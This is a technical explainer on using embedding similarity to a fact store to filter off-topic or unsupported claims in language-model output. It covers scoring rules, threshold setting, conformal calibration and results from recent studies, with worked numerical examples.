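Training an encoder on claims helps more than making it larger. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga fine-tuned the retrieval encoder BGE-M3 on 28,000 pairs of similar claims. The mean cosine distance between similar claims fell slightly, from 0.2185 to 0.1993, while the distance between dissimilar ones rose from 0.4219 to 0.522. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.32, which leaves more room for a threshold. The dissimilar pairs are a fairly hard test because they came from a nearest-neighbour search.

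On the largest collection, though, the encoder wrongly separated matching claims 25% less often (6,383 times, down from 8,474) but wrongly merged different claims only 7% less often (3,258 times, down from 3,495). In a filter, wrong separations cause false rejections and wrong merges cause false acceptances, so this kind of training would mainly help the filter accept good claims that use unusual wording.

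An encoder can be good at finding the best passage in the store but poor at showing that no passage is good enough, and retrieval rankings measure only the first ability. Even specialist encoders can have this weakness. *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (2024) compared six encoders on medical questions. MedCPT, which was trained on biomedical text, gave the most accurate answers on one medical exam dataset but had the lowest AUROC for detecting questions that the store could not answer. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random bad item as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

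If the claims come in several languages, translation is worth trying. Lenc, Cífka and colleagues (2025), in *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, matched social media posts to existing fact-checks by cosine similarity. They used English translations throughout because multilingual encoders had not done well enough. Their system placed seventh when the post and fact-check shared a language and ninth when they didn't.

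Another option is to keep the encoder and transform its embeddings. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) does this for off-topic questions by projecting the embeddings onto a smaller set of axes fitted to each knowledge base. Such a projection has to be versioned with the store, because a large enough change to the store requires refitting it.

### Building the index

Rules that use several neighbours are more sensitive to the facts an approximate index misses, because missing any one of those neighbours lowers the average. Exact search is often fast enough to use instead. Sun and colleagues, whose image detector is discussed below, ran an exact search over the roughly 1.3 million training images of ImageNet. The whole check took 10.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 when they searched a random 1% of the images.

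Keeping only 1% of the facts barely reduced accuracy, with false acceptances at 39.2% instead of 38.5%. A filter that only checks whether a claim is on topic could probably use a similarly small sample of a large store. This would not work for a filter that checks whether the facts support a claim, because the one supporting fact would usually be among the 99% dropped.

### One claim at a time

The arithmetic of long units also applies to long answers. An answer of four related sentences, each in the store word for word, might have a similarity of only 0.79 to each of them, so the filter would reject a correct answer. Averaging can also hide errors. Under the same assumptions, replacing one of the four sentences with a false one on the same subject produces an answer with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original.

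Length also changes the similarity between unrelated texts. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and measured their average similarity. With BGE, the average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, while with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A single threshold for texts of very different lengths would therefore be stricter for some lengths than for others, by an amount that depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu tried a common correction, which subtracts the average vector and rescales the result, but with DeBERTa similarity was still high for very short and very long comments and low in between.

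It is better to split an answer before scoring it. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Deepchecks does this. Its program cuts the output into pieces of at most 60 tokens, which almost never breaks a sentence unnaturally. A small classifier then removes greetings, titles and other text that states no fact. Without this step, a distance filter would count "Hope this helps!" as an unsupported claim, because it is far from every fact in the store. The program then finds separate evidence for each remaining claim and passes the claim and its evidence to an entailment model.

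*JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for the resulting claims: the question and answer together must fully support each claim, the claims must capture every checkable fact in the text, and each claim must make sense alone. The source text should include the question because many answers are incomplete without it. "On July 20, 1969" answers "When did Eagle land on the Moon?", but the embedding of that phrase alone is close to those of facts about anything that happened that summer. A rewritten claim should therefore include the subject and replace pronouns with names and phrases like "last year" with dates.

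A name does not always identify the subject of a claim. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Out of context, that claim can be supported by a document about a different Ann Jansson. They use the term "molecular fact" for a claim that identifies its subject uniquely with as little added information as possible. Their method prompts a language model to say whether a name is ambiguous and which detail would resolve the ambiguity, such as a profession or a birth year, and then to rewrite the claim.

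They tried this on 726 claims about people who share a name, with an automatic checker that compared each claim with the biographies of all the namesakes:

| Version of the claim | Average words | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Cautious rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Free rewriting | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

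Every form of rewriting helped, but even with the best one, the checker misjudged most of the unsupported claims. The checker was a trained model that reads both texts, so an embedding filter might gain more or less from the same rewriting.

Adding too much detail causes a different error. In another of their examples, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim that the *compilation* album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released in 2018. If the evidence doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects the claim even though the date is correct. Gunjal and Durrett judged that excess detail affected 9.6% of claims with free rewriting and 1.7% with cautious rewriting. In an embedding filter, extra words also move the claim away from a stored fact that lacks them. The simplest precaution is to apply the same rewriting step to stored facts and claims, so that both contain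 "the Apollo 11 lunar module, Eagle".

Xu and colleagues wrote a separate search query for each claim. Searching with the claims themselves lowered their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.82 points. They were searching the web, where a short query works better than a full statement. This step matters less for a store of single-fact statements, because the claim and the fact already have the same form.

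### Five scoring rules

Let $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_k$ be the claim's similarities to its $k$ nearest facts.

**Closest fact.** The score is $s_1$, as in the basic rule. This suits a check for support, and every acceptance is easy to explain by pointing to a single sentence. But one bad entry in the store can let a bad claim through.

The mean-of-*k* rule scores a claim as $\frac1k\sum_i s_i$. No single entry determines the verdict, so the score is a steadier measure of whether the claim is on topic.

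**Similarity-weighted mean.** Each neighbour counts in proportion to its own similarity:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i}=\bar s+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\bar s},$$

where $\bar s$ is the plain mean and $\operatorname{Var}(s)$ is the average squared deviation from it. If the similarities are positive, the score lies between the plain mean and the closest match, and the second form shows that it rewards uneven neighbours. This makes it a reasonable compromise when some facts have company in the store and others stand alone.

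However, this score can fall when a claim's neighbours become closer. A claim with similarities of 0.84, 0.10 and 0.10 scores 0.70. If the store gains two loosely related facts and the similarities become 0.84, 0.25 and 0.25, the score falls to 0.62, and a threshold of 0.65 would now reject the claim. Under the closest-fact rule or the plain mean, closer neighbours never lower the score.

**Distance to the *k*-th neighbour.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use this rule to flag images unlike any that a classifier saw in training. They scale the embeddings to length 1 and accept an input if

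$$-r_k\ge\lambda,\qquad r_k=\sqrt{2(1-s_k)},$$

where $r_k$ is the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th neighbour and $\lambda$ is a threshold. For a fact filter, this is the same as requiring at least $k$ facts above some level of similarity.

The ball of radius $r_k$ around the input reaches its $k$-th neighbour and contains $k$ of the $n$ stored points, so a small $r_k$ means a densely populated region. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding $r_k$ matches the best possible decision based on this density estimate, provided that bad inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions. This assumption is reasonable for off-topic claims but poor for false claims about the right subject, which lie inside the dense regions. Without scaling the vectors, the false acceptance rate was about 61 percentage points higher.

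**Local outlier factor.** This method, which Breunig and colleagues published in 2000, compares the density around the claim with the density around its neighbours. Let $d_k(f)$ be the distance from a stored fact $f$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, and $N_k(c)$ the claim's $k$ nearest facts. Then

$$\text{reach}(c,f)=\max\{d_k(f),\,d(c,f)\},\qquad \text{dens}(c)=\Big[\tfrac1k\sum_{f\in N_k(c)}\text{reach}(c,f)\Big]^{-1},$$

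$$\text{LOF}(c)=\frac1k\sum_{f\in N_k(c)}\frac{\text{dens}(f)}{\text{dens}(c)}.$$

A value near 1 means that facts are about as densely packed around the claim as around its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier. Suppose a claim is 0.20 from each of its neighbours. If those facts are typically 0.05 apart, the factor is 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the claim looks out of place. If they are typically 0.25 apart, the maximum in the formula raises every distance to 0.25, and the factor is 1. A fixed similarity threshold would give the same result in both cases, so the factor is useful when a store has thousands of facts on one subject and a few dozen on another.

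Broestl and colleagues use the local outlier factor to remove irrelevant test questions before they measure coverage. They point out that it can identify isolated questions but not the reason they are isolated. Sun and colleagues compared it on images with a simpler rule, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. When they set both methods to accept 95% of familiar images, the local outlier factor also accepted 40.1% of unfamiliar ones, while the simpler rule accepted 11.1%.

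### Claims A and B

Suppose the three facts nearest to claim A include one strong match and two weak ones, with similarities of 0.84, 0.52 and 0.50, while claim B has three moderate matches, with similarities of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69.

| Rule | Claim A | Claim B | Threshold | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest fact | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 | A only |
| Mean of three | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 | B only |
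| Similarity-weighted mean | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | both |
| Third neighbour | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 | B only |

For claim A, the weighted mean is (0.84² + 0.52² + 0.50²)/(0.84 + 0.52 + 0.50) = 1.226/1.86 = 0.66. For claim B, weighting changes almost nothing because the three similarities are nearly equal. (The local outlier factor is missing from the table because it also needs the distances between the stored facts.)

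Adjusting the thresholds would not make the rules agree, because the closest-fact rule ranks A above B and the other three rank B above A. For instance, no threshold on the weighted mean accepts A and rejects B. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding which kind of evidence counts for more.

### When one match is enough

One strong match should be enough when the store is sparse and its facts are distinct. In the Apollo 11 store, only one sentence gives the landing date. The next-closest sentences are about the launch and the moonwalk, and their distance has no bearing on whether the date is right. Using the mean of three would worsen the score of a good claim in this situation, and claim A looks like such a case.

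Requiring several matches makes more sense when the store is dense and nobody has checked each entry closely, as when a program has collected sentences from hundreds of documents. A true statement about the subject will then usually have several near neighbours. A claim with just one may have matched a stray or mistaken sentence, so claim A looks suspicious in this kind of store. But requiring several matches doesn't protect against an entire stray document. A claim about birds would find enough close neighbours in the index fund store's bird document to satisfy any such rule.

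### Choosing *k*

Duplicates can defeat the purpose of requiring several matches. This is what happens to claim A, with *k* set to 3, as copies of its closest fact accumulate:

| Copies of the closest fact | Three nearest similarities | Mean | Third neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

One extra copy lifts the mean over 0.65, although it adds no new information to the store. Under the third-neighbour rule, the claim doesn't pass until there are three copies. The local outlier factor fails in the opposite direction. If a fact has at least *k* exact duplicates, its distance to its own *k*-th neighbour is zero and its density is infinite, so any claim that isn't identical to it looks like an extreme outlier.

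Raising *k* above the usual number of copies helps only where the store has enough other facts nearby. If *k* is 10 and the store has four facts on a subject, six of the neighbours must come from other subjects, and the filter rejects good claims on that subject. Removing the duplicates, or counting only one neighbour per source, works better. Identifying duplicates by similarity alone is risky, since a sentence about the Apollo 12 landing may be nearly identical to one about Apollo 11. An entailment model is safer because it can check whether each sentence follows from the other, as it must if the two mean the same thing.

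The best *k* also grows with the store. Sun and colleagues got the best results with *k* = 1,000 on all of ImageNet, which has about 1,000 images per category, and with *k* = 10 on a 1% sample. A fact store might hold only one sentence on a given point, so values as large as 1,000 make sense only for judging a claim's topic, and only in a very large store.

The exact choice of distance score may not matter much for judging topic. Sun and colleagues found that the *k*-th distance and the mean of *k* distances performed about equally well. On medical questions, *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* reports detection error rates of 2.5% for the closest match, 2.1% for the *k*-th neighbour and 2.4% for the mean of *k* with one store, and of 1.5%, 0.9% and 1.0% with another. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) applied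 Sun's detector to radar images with *k* at 1, 10 and 100. The share of images it flagged usually changed by less than ten percentage points. The largest change was 19 points, on a set of only 114 images. They also found that a flag poorly predicted whether the classifier would get an image wrong.

All of these tests concern inputs from outside the familiar range. To separate supported claims from unsupported ones on the same subject, it is better to start with the closest-fact rule on a store without duplicates, because each acceptance then depends on one stored sentence that a person can read and compare with the claim.

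## Setting the threshold

Under the closest-fact rule, the threshold can be defined as the largest cosine distance at which the filter still accepts a claim, so a higher threshold lets more claims through. A bad claim is an off-topic one if the filter checks topic, or an unsupported one if it checks support.

Developers can choose the number in four main ways:

| Procedure | Data it needs | Usual failure |
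|---|---|---|
| Keep the software's default | none | the number suits a different encoder and store |
| Take a quantile of the distances within the store | the store | good generated claims lie farther out than stored facts do |
| Try many thresholds on labelled claims | labelled good and bad claims | the winner does worse on new claims |
| Conformal calibration | labelled claims of one kind, or of both | the promised error rate holds, but the filter is useless |

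### Defaults that come with the software

The Provenance Embeddings check from Guardrails AI compares each sentence of the output with its *k* nearest chunks of source text and leaves the choice of encoder to the developer. A second check, Guardrails AI's *Similar To Document*, compares the output with one reference document and requires a cosine similarity of 0.7. In its example, a paragraph about large language models passes against another paragraph on the same subject, and one about graph neural networks fails. On a single scale, the company's published settings are far apart:

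| Setting | Encoder | Cosine similarity it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance default, distance 0.8 | developer's choice | 0.20 |
| Provenance example, distance 0.2 | paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 |
| Provenance tutorial, distance 0.3 | Cohere's embed-english-light-v2.0 | 0.70 |
| Similar To Document default, similarity 0.7 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.70 |

Guardrails AI's tutorial *Adding Provenance guardrails to the workflow* uses a threshold of 0.3, which it describes as "more sensitive than usual". It applies the check to five sentences of advice about retraining a cat to use a litter box. The check deletes the advice to put the box away from busy and noisy areas, although the source recommends "a quiet, low-traffic spot". It keeps a sentence that tells owners not to confine the cat to one room, although the source recommends confinement in some cases. No threshold would fix both errors,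 because the wrongly deleted sentence scored as farther from the source than the wrongly kept one.

These numbers don't carry over to other encoders, because some encoders place unrelated texts much closer together than others do, as Liu and Shu found.

The right threshold also depends on the size of the store, because each added fact may be closer to a claim than its current nearest match. Suppose an off-topic claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling within the threshold distance of any given fact, independently of the others. It would pass the filter about 1% of the time with 100 facts in the store, and 63% of the time with 10,000. Real facts are not independent, so the true increase would be smaller, but a threshold that worked on a small pilot store can still be too loose for the full one.

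Even with the same encoder and collection, a fixed threshold can keep very different shares of the relevant text from one query to the next. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) filtered text snippets by their similarity to a question. A threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across queries. Raising the threshold to 0.60 lowered the average to 43%.

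### A quantile of the distances within the store

A developer with no labelled claims can set the threshold using the distances between stored facts. After removing duplicates, the developer finds the distance from each fact to its nearest other fact and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of these distances. The reasoning is that 95% of the stored facts would pass, so about 95% of new correct claims should pass too.

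A threshold based on the distances between stored facts can be too strict for generated claims. Stored facts have usually gone through the same splitting and rewriting steps, often come from the same few documents, and repeat phrases such as "the Apollo 11 lunar module, Eagle". A language model uses different wording, sometimes adds details, and combines facts that the store keeps separate, so its good claims tend to lie farther from the store than the stored facts lie from one another. If the threshold is set at 0.20 because 95% of stored facts have a neighbour within that distance, but only 70% of good generated claims do, the filter will reject 30% of good claims instead of the expected 5%. Near-duplicates that remain after the clean-up make this worse because they lower the quantile used as the threshold.

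For a support filter, the quantile can also give a threshold that is too loose. This is likely in a small store of distinct facts, like the one about Apollo 11, where each fact's nearest neighbour is a different fact. The distance between the launch date and the landing date doesn't show how far a paraphrase of the landing date may be from the stored fact.

The quantile is about right only for sentences that the same editors would add to the store next. For any other text, the developer needs a sample of the model's outputs. A few hundred outputs, split into claims by the same program that the live filter will use, are more informative than any number of stored facts.

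### A sweep over labelled claims

For a sweep, people label a sample of real claims as good or bad, preferably without seeing the distances. A program then tries many thresholds and counts the errors at each. Suppose that six good claims have distances of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.31, and four bad ones have distances of 0.18, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.55. Three of the possible thresholds give these results:

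| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost if a false acceptance is five times as bad | Cost if a false rejection is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

All three thresholds produce two errors, and no threshold produces fewer, so the developer has to choose by deciding how bad each kind of error is. A false rejection may only require another call to the model, whereas a false acceptance in a medical leaflet could hurt someone.

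The mix of claims matters as well. Labelled samples often contain extra bad claims, because bad claims are scarce and people go looking for them. If $\pi$ is the share of bad claims in real use, and $c_A$ and $c_R$ are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection, the quantity to minimise is

$$c_A\,\pi\,\text{FA}(\tau)+c_R\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FR}(\tau),$$

where FA is the share of bad claims that pass at threshold $\tau$ and FR the share of good claims that fail. In the example, 40% of the claims are bad. If the real figure were 4%, false rejections would deserve much more weight than the raw counts give them.

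The threshold that does best in a sweep on one sample does so partly by luck, so a fair estimate of its error rates needs a second labelled sample that wasn't used to choose it. Small samples also leave the estimate uncertain. If none of 40 bad claims gets through, the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 7%.

If the developer makes up bad claims about an unrelated subject, almost any threshold separates them from the good ones. The developer then learns little from the sweep about which threshold would catch the claims a model produces when it drifts slightly off the subject or gets a detail wrong.

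### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration also uses labelled claims, but it fixes one error rate in advance and finds the threshold by counting. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distance distribution. It can be calibrated on either good claims or bad ones, and the threshold and the guarantee depend on which are used.

Take 600 good claims and sort their distances from smallest to largest, $d_{(1)}\le\dots\le d_{(600)}$. Now a new good claim arrives. If it is the same kind of claim as the others, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 601 places in the combined order (ignoring ties). With the threshold at $d_{(k)}$, the filter accepts the new claim if it lands in one of the first *k* places, which has probability $k/601$. For this to be at least 95%, *k* must be at least 570.95, so the threshold is the 571st smallest distance. The chance of rejecting a good claim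 is then 30/601, or 4.99%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general rule for *n* claims and an error rate $\alpha$:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The other version starts from 600 bad claims. The filter now accepts only claims strictly closer than $d_{(k)}$, the $k$th smallest distance, and it accepts a new bad claim with probability $k/601$. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) rounds 601 × 0.05 = 30.05 up and sets the threshold at the 31st smallest distance. That bounds false acceptances at 31/601, or 5.16%, slightly over the 5% target. Rounding down, as in a lemma in *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets* (2024), sets the threshold at the 30th and gives a bound of 4.99%. The difference hardly matters with 600 claims, but with 30, rounding up gives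 a bound of 6.5% and rounding down gives 3.2%.

| | Calibrate on good claims | Calibrate on bad claims |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 571st smallest distance | 30th (31st if rounded up) |
| Bounds | false rejections, at 4.99% | false acceptances, at 4.99% (5.16%) |
| Leaves open | how many bad claims pass | how many good claims fail |

Good claims are usually much easier to collect than bad ones. If 10% of a model's output is bad, collecting 600 good claims requires labelling about 670 outputs, while collecting 600 bad ones requires labelling about 6,000. With fewer than 19 claims, neither version can meet a 5% target, because the formula gives a position past the end of the list.

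The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration samples, so any single sample gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose. With 600 good claims in the sample, the actual false rejection rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, according to a formula in Angelopoulos and Bates. With 60 claims, the standard deviation is 2.7 points. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

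In their snippet experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated the threshold on some topics and tested it on others, with targets from 60% to 95%. The filter kept at least the intended share of relevant snippets each time. A language model supplied the labels, and the researchers reviewed a tenth of them. The calibrated threshold is still a single fixed number, so the method controls only the average share kept, and the filter can too keep more on some queries than on others.

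### When the new claims differ from the old

The step about the 601 places assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 601 claims is equally likely. Nobody should be able to tell from the distances alone which claim is new.

Calibration is easy to get wrong in practice. A developer might switch to another language model or prompt after calibrating. Someone might also add facts to the store because the filter rejected calibration claims that needed them, which makes those claims closer to the store than new ones will be. Claims from the same answer also tend to resemble each other, so 600 claims from 50 answers provide much less information than 600 independent claims.

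In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select retrieved passages. They found that this improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but that the conformal guarantee does not hold in general because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

If the store grows, the developer can reset the threshold by recomputing the distances of the calibration claims and taking the 571st again. A topic filter needs new labels only if the boundary of the subject has moved. With a support filter, someone has to recheck the claims labelled unsupported, since the new facts may support some of them.

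Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version for when the mix of subjects changes in a known way, which gives more weight to calibration examples from subjects that have become more common. For slow drift, they suggest giving more weight to recent examples. This reduces the effective sample size. For example, if each example counts 1% less than the next newer one, 600 examples are equivalent to about 200 equally weighted ones.

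A filter can also meet its average error limit while performing badly on one group of claims. If 5% of the claims are about the astronauts' families, a filter could reject every good claim in that group and still meet a 5% limit on false rejections. Calibrating each group separately prevents this, but requires a few hundred claims per group.

### A guarantee that means nothing

The filter can be worthless even when exchangeability holds. Suppose that good and bad claims have the same distribution of distances. A threshold calibrated to accept 5% of bad claims will then accept only 5% of good ones. A threshold calibrated to accept 95% of good claims will also accept 95% of bad ones. Rejecting 95% of claims at random would satisfy the same 5% limit on false acceptances as the first threshold. Sinha calls such a guarantee "operationally meaningless".

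Conformal calibration only sets the distance threshold. It can't separate true claims from false ones where their distances overlap, so a guaranteed rate for one error, such as accepting false claims, is informative only alongside a measured rate for the other, rejecting true claims.

### Two thresholds and an "unsure" zone

A developer with labelled good and bad claims can calibrate one threshold on each set and use both. Suppose the 30th smallest distance among the bad claims is 0.15 and the 571st smallest among the good ones is 0.35. The filter accepts claims closer than 0.15, rejects those beyond 0.35, and marks those in between as "unsure". It then accepts at most 5% of bad claims and rejects at most 5% of good ones.

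Angelopoulos and Bates describe the general form of this method, which calibrates each class separately. A label remains possible unless its own threshold rules it out, and in the middle zone both labels remain possible.

The more the two groups' distances overlap, the fewer claims the filter now decides. In the worst case, where the two groups have identical distances, it leaves about 90% of claims undecided. This failure is at least visible, whereas a single threshold can discard nearly every good claim without any sign that it has done so. An entailment model or a person can then judge the undecided claims, provided there are not too many.

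Sometimes the order is reversed. For example, the good claims' threshold might be 0.20 and the bad claims' 0.40. The groups are then so far apart that any single threshold between 0.20 and 0.40 keeps both error rates under 5%, so no unsure zone is needed.

### Conformal-RAG

In 2025, Feng, Sui and colleagues, in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, combined embedding similarity with conformal calibration in a system called Conformal-RAG. It filters answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. For a question *x*, a claim *c* and a set of retrieved documents *D*, the score is

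$$R(c)=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{d\in D}\ \text{sim}(x,d)\cdot\text{sim}(c,d)\Big).$$

A claim scores well only if some document is close to both the claim and the question. In one example, the question is how soon after a cocktail someone can take Tylenol. The claim that no exact waiting time is specified for alcohol metabolism scores 0.231, and a claim about advice from Britain's National Health Service scores 0.472. With the threshold at 0.257, the first goes and the second stays. Feng and colleagues consider the deleted claim factual but irrelevant to the question. (Multiplying two similarities also shrinks the scale. Two similarities of 0.5 give 0.25, so a threshold of 0.257 is less lenient than it looks.)

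GPT-4o labels each claim in the calibration answers as true or false, using a reference answer. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. It sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of calibration answers. With $\alpha=0.15$, at least 85% of new answers should contain no false claims after filtering, assuming exchangeability and correct labels.

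On FActScore, a benchmark of biographies, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of claims to reach the 85% target. A baseline that used the language model's own confidence, without the documents, removed 86.8%. Better scoring doesn't explain all of the difference. Feng and colleagues point out that a model writing from documents makes fewer false claims, so the filter can keep nearly everything at lenient targets.

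### Three studies from 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, later tested the approach under harder conditions, using biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. They always gave the model a suitable reference text. They scored claims with language models and entailment models instead of embedding distance, but the calibration step was the same. At strict targets, the filter often removed every claim. The usual measure counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claim.

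They also deliberately broke exchangeability. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims from the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Also adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target, but left many more answers empty. Small entailment models did as well as the language-model scorers or better, using a small fraction of the computation.

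Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied Conformal-RAG's score to questions that may need up to three rounds of searching. They tested two models on three sets of 60 questions, using half of each set for calibration and half for testing, and averaged over 100 random splits. A follow-up, Rehman and Yeh's *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), had the model decide for itself whether to search again, and used the newer GPT-6 Luna alongside Llama 3.1 8B. The ranges below cover the six combinations of model and question set in each study, at the 95% target:

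| | Searches in set rounds | Searches chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 4.41–31.09% | 10.72–43.16% |
| Answers with any claim left | 9.70–51.40% | 17.23–60.17% |
| Fully supported, among those answers | 71.72–95.05% | 89.14–95.56% |

In the first study, 95.80–97.20% of answers were fully supported when empty answers counted as supported, compared with 55.60–76.03% without a filter. But in the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on search-engine questions, almost all of the gain came from empty answers. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 64.60% to 9.70%, while the share of those that were fully supported rose only from 70.28% to 71.72%. GPT-6 Luna did better on the same benchmark in the second study. The share of its answers that were fully supported rose from 65.33% without a filter to 89.14% at the 95% target, although only 17.23% of questions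 still got an answer.

The threshold is this strict partly because the calibration sets are small. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the rule picks the highest of the 30 ranked scores, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the set determines the threshold. With a larger set, a few unsupported claims could score above the threshold. In both studies, the same model wrote the answers and judged whether they were supported, so labeling errors may also contribute.

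### A similarity is not a probability

Using similarities as probabilities, as Tarau proposed, requires converting them first, because Chakraborty and colleagues note that such scores are "typically uncalibrated". The simplest conversion is to group labelled claims by similarity, for example from 0.75 to 0.85, and use the share of good claims in each group as the probability. With less data, fitting a smooth curve to the labels works better than counting in narrow groups.

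Even with the same encoder and store, the chance that a claim with a given similarity score is good depends on how common bad claims are. Suppose good claims are three times as likely as bad ones to score around 0.80. If 90% of all claims are good, the odds that a claim with that score is good are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, or a 96% chance. If half of all claims are good, the chance is 75%, and if only 10% are, it is 25%.

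The same effect makes a filter's rejections less trustworthy than its error rates suggest. Suppose that a model produces 1,000 claims, 100 of them off topic, and that the filter catches 95% of the off-topic claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 185 rejections are right, or 51%. If the model produced just 10 off-topic claims in 1,000, fewer than one rejection in ten would be right. Filtering reduces the share of off-topic claims from 10% to 0.6%, or 5 of the 815 accepted. The filter is therefore good at cleaning up output, but its rejections are poor evidence that a model has gone wrong. For nine in ten rejections to be right at the same catch rate, the filter could wrongly reject only 10 of the 900 good claims, or about 1%.

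Ordinary conformal calibration controls the error rate among good claims or among bad claims, not the share of verdicts that are right. *CiteGuard*, a 2026 method for checking citations, aims to control a share of that kind. It converts each claim's score into a p-value, which measures how unusual such a good score would be for an unsupported claim. With 600 bad calibration claims, the standard conformal p-value is (1 + k)/601, where k is the number of bad claims that score at least as well.

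The method then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which claims to keep. Given *m* claims and a tolerated share *q* of unsupported claims among those kept, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most $iq/m$, and keeps the first *i* claims. The cut-off is therefore looser when a batch contains more claims with low p-values. A developer who cares more about wrongly rejecting good claims can instead compute p-values from good calibration claims and limit the share of good claims among those rejected.

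## How well distance finds off-topic and ungrounded text

A filter works only as well as distance separates good claims from bad ones, however carefully a developer sets the threshold. Distance follows topic fairly closely. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), two language models rated 200 pairs of model outputs on how much the two texts shared a main topic. The ratings had rank correlations of −0.75 and −0.73 with cosine distance, where −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with less shared topic. It is harder to detect whether the stored facts support a claim, and some of the best-looking results for this come from tests that were easier than real use.

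### Questions outside a knowledge base

*Knowing When Not to Answer* checks whether a user's question is on topic before the system writes anything. It first finds the principal components of the documents' embeddings, which are perpendicular directions, each capturing as much as possible of the variation among the documents left by the ones before it. The researchers keep a few of the first 200, either those that capture the most variation or those on which known on-topic and off-topic questions differ most. In the simplest versions, projecting a question's embedding onto these components reduces it from 768 numbers to about 15 or fewer.

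In one of those versions, labelled questions within a fixed radius of the new question vote on whether it is on topic. If there are none within the radius, the detector rejects the question. The table compares its accuracy with that of a plain nearest-neighbour rule on the full embeddings:

| Test questions | Projection and vote | Nearest neighbours, no projection |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | 98.5% | 97.6% |
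| Substance use | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| StackExchange forums | 91.3% | 95.8% |
| MS MARCO web searches | 87.6% | 93.5% |
| COVID-19, with model-written attacks | 93.7% | 74.3% |
| Substance use, with model-written attacks | 87.0% | 77.1% |
| COVID-19, with real messages from 4chan users | 76.1% | 70.6% |

In the first four rows, half the questions came from other subjects, and both methods did well. The plain rule did better on three of the four, so the projection mainly saves computation.

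The projection looks better on the hostile questions, but that may be partly because it rejects almost everything. Three other detectors in the study all had an accuracy of 76.6% on the 201 messages in the 4chan test. A detector that rejected every message would get the same result if 154 of them were off topic. The paper reports that most of the attack questions fell outside the detector's boundaries.

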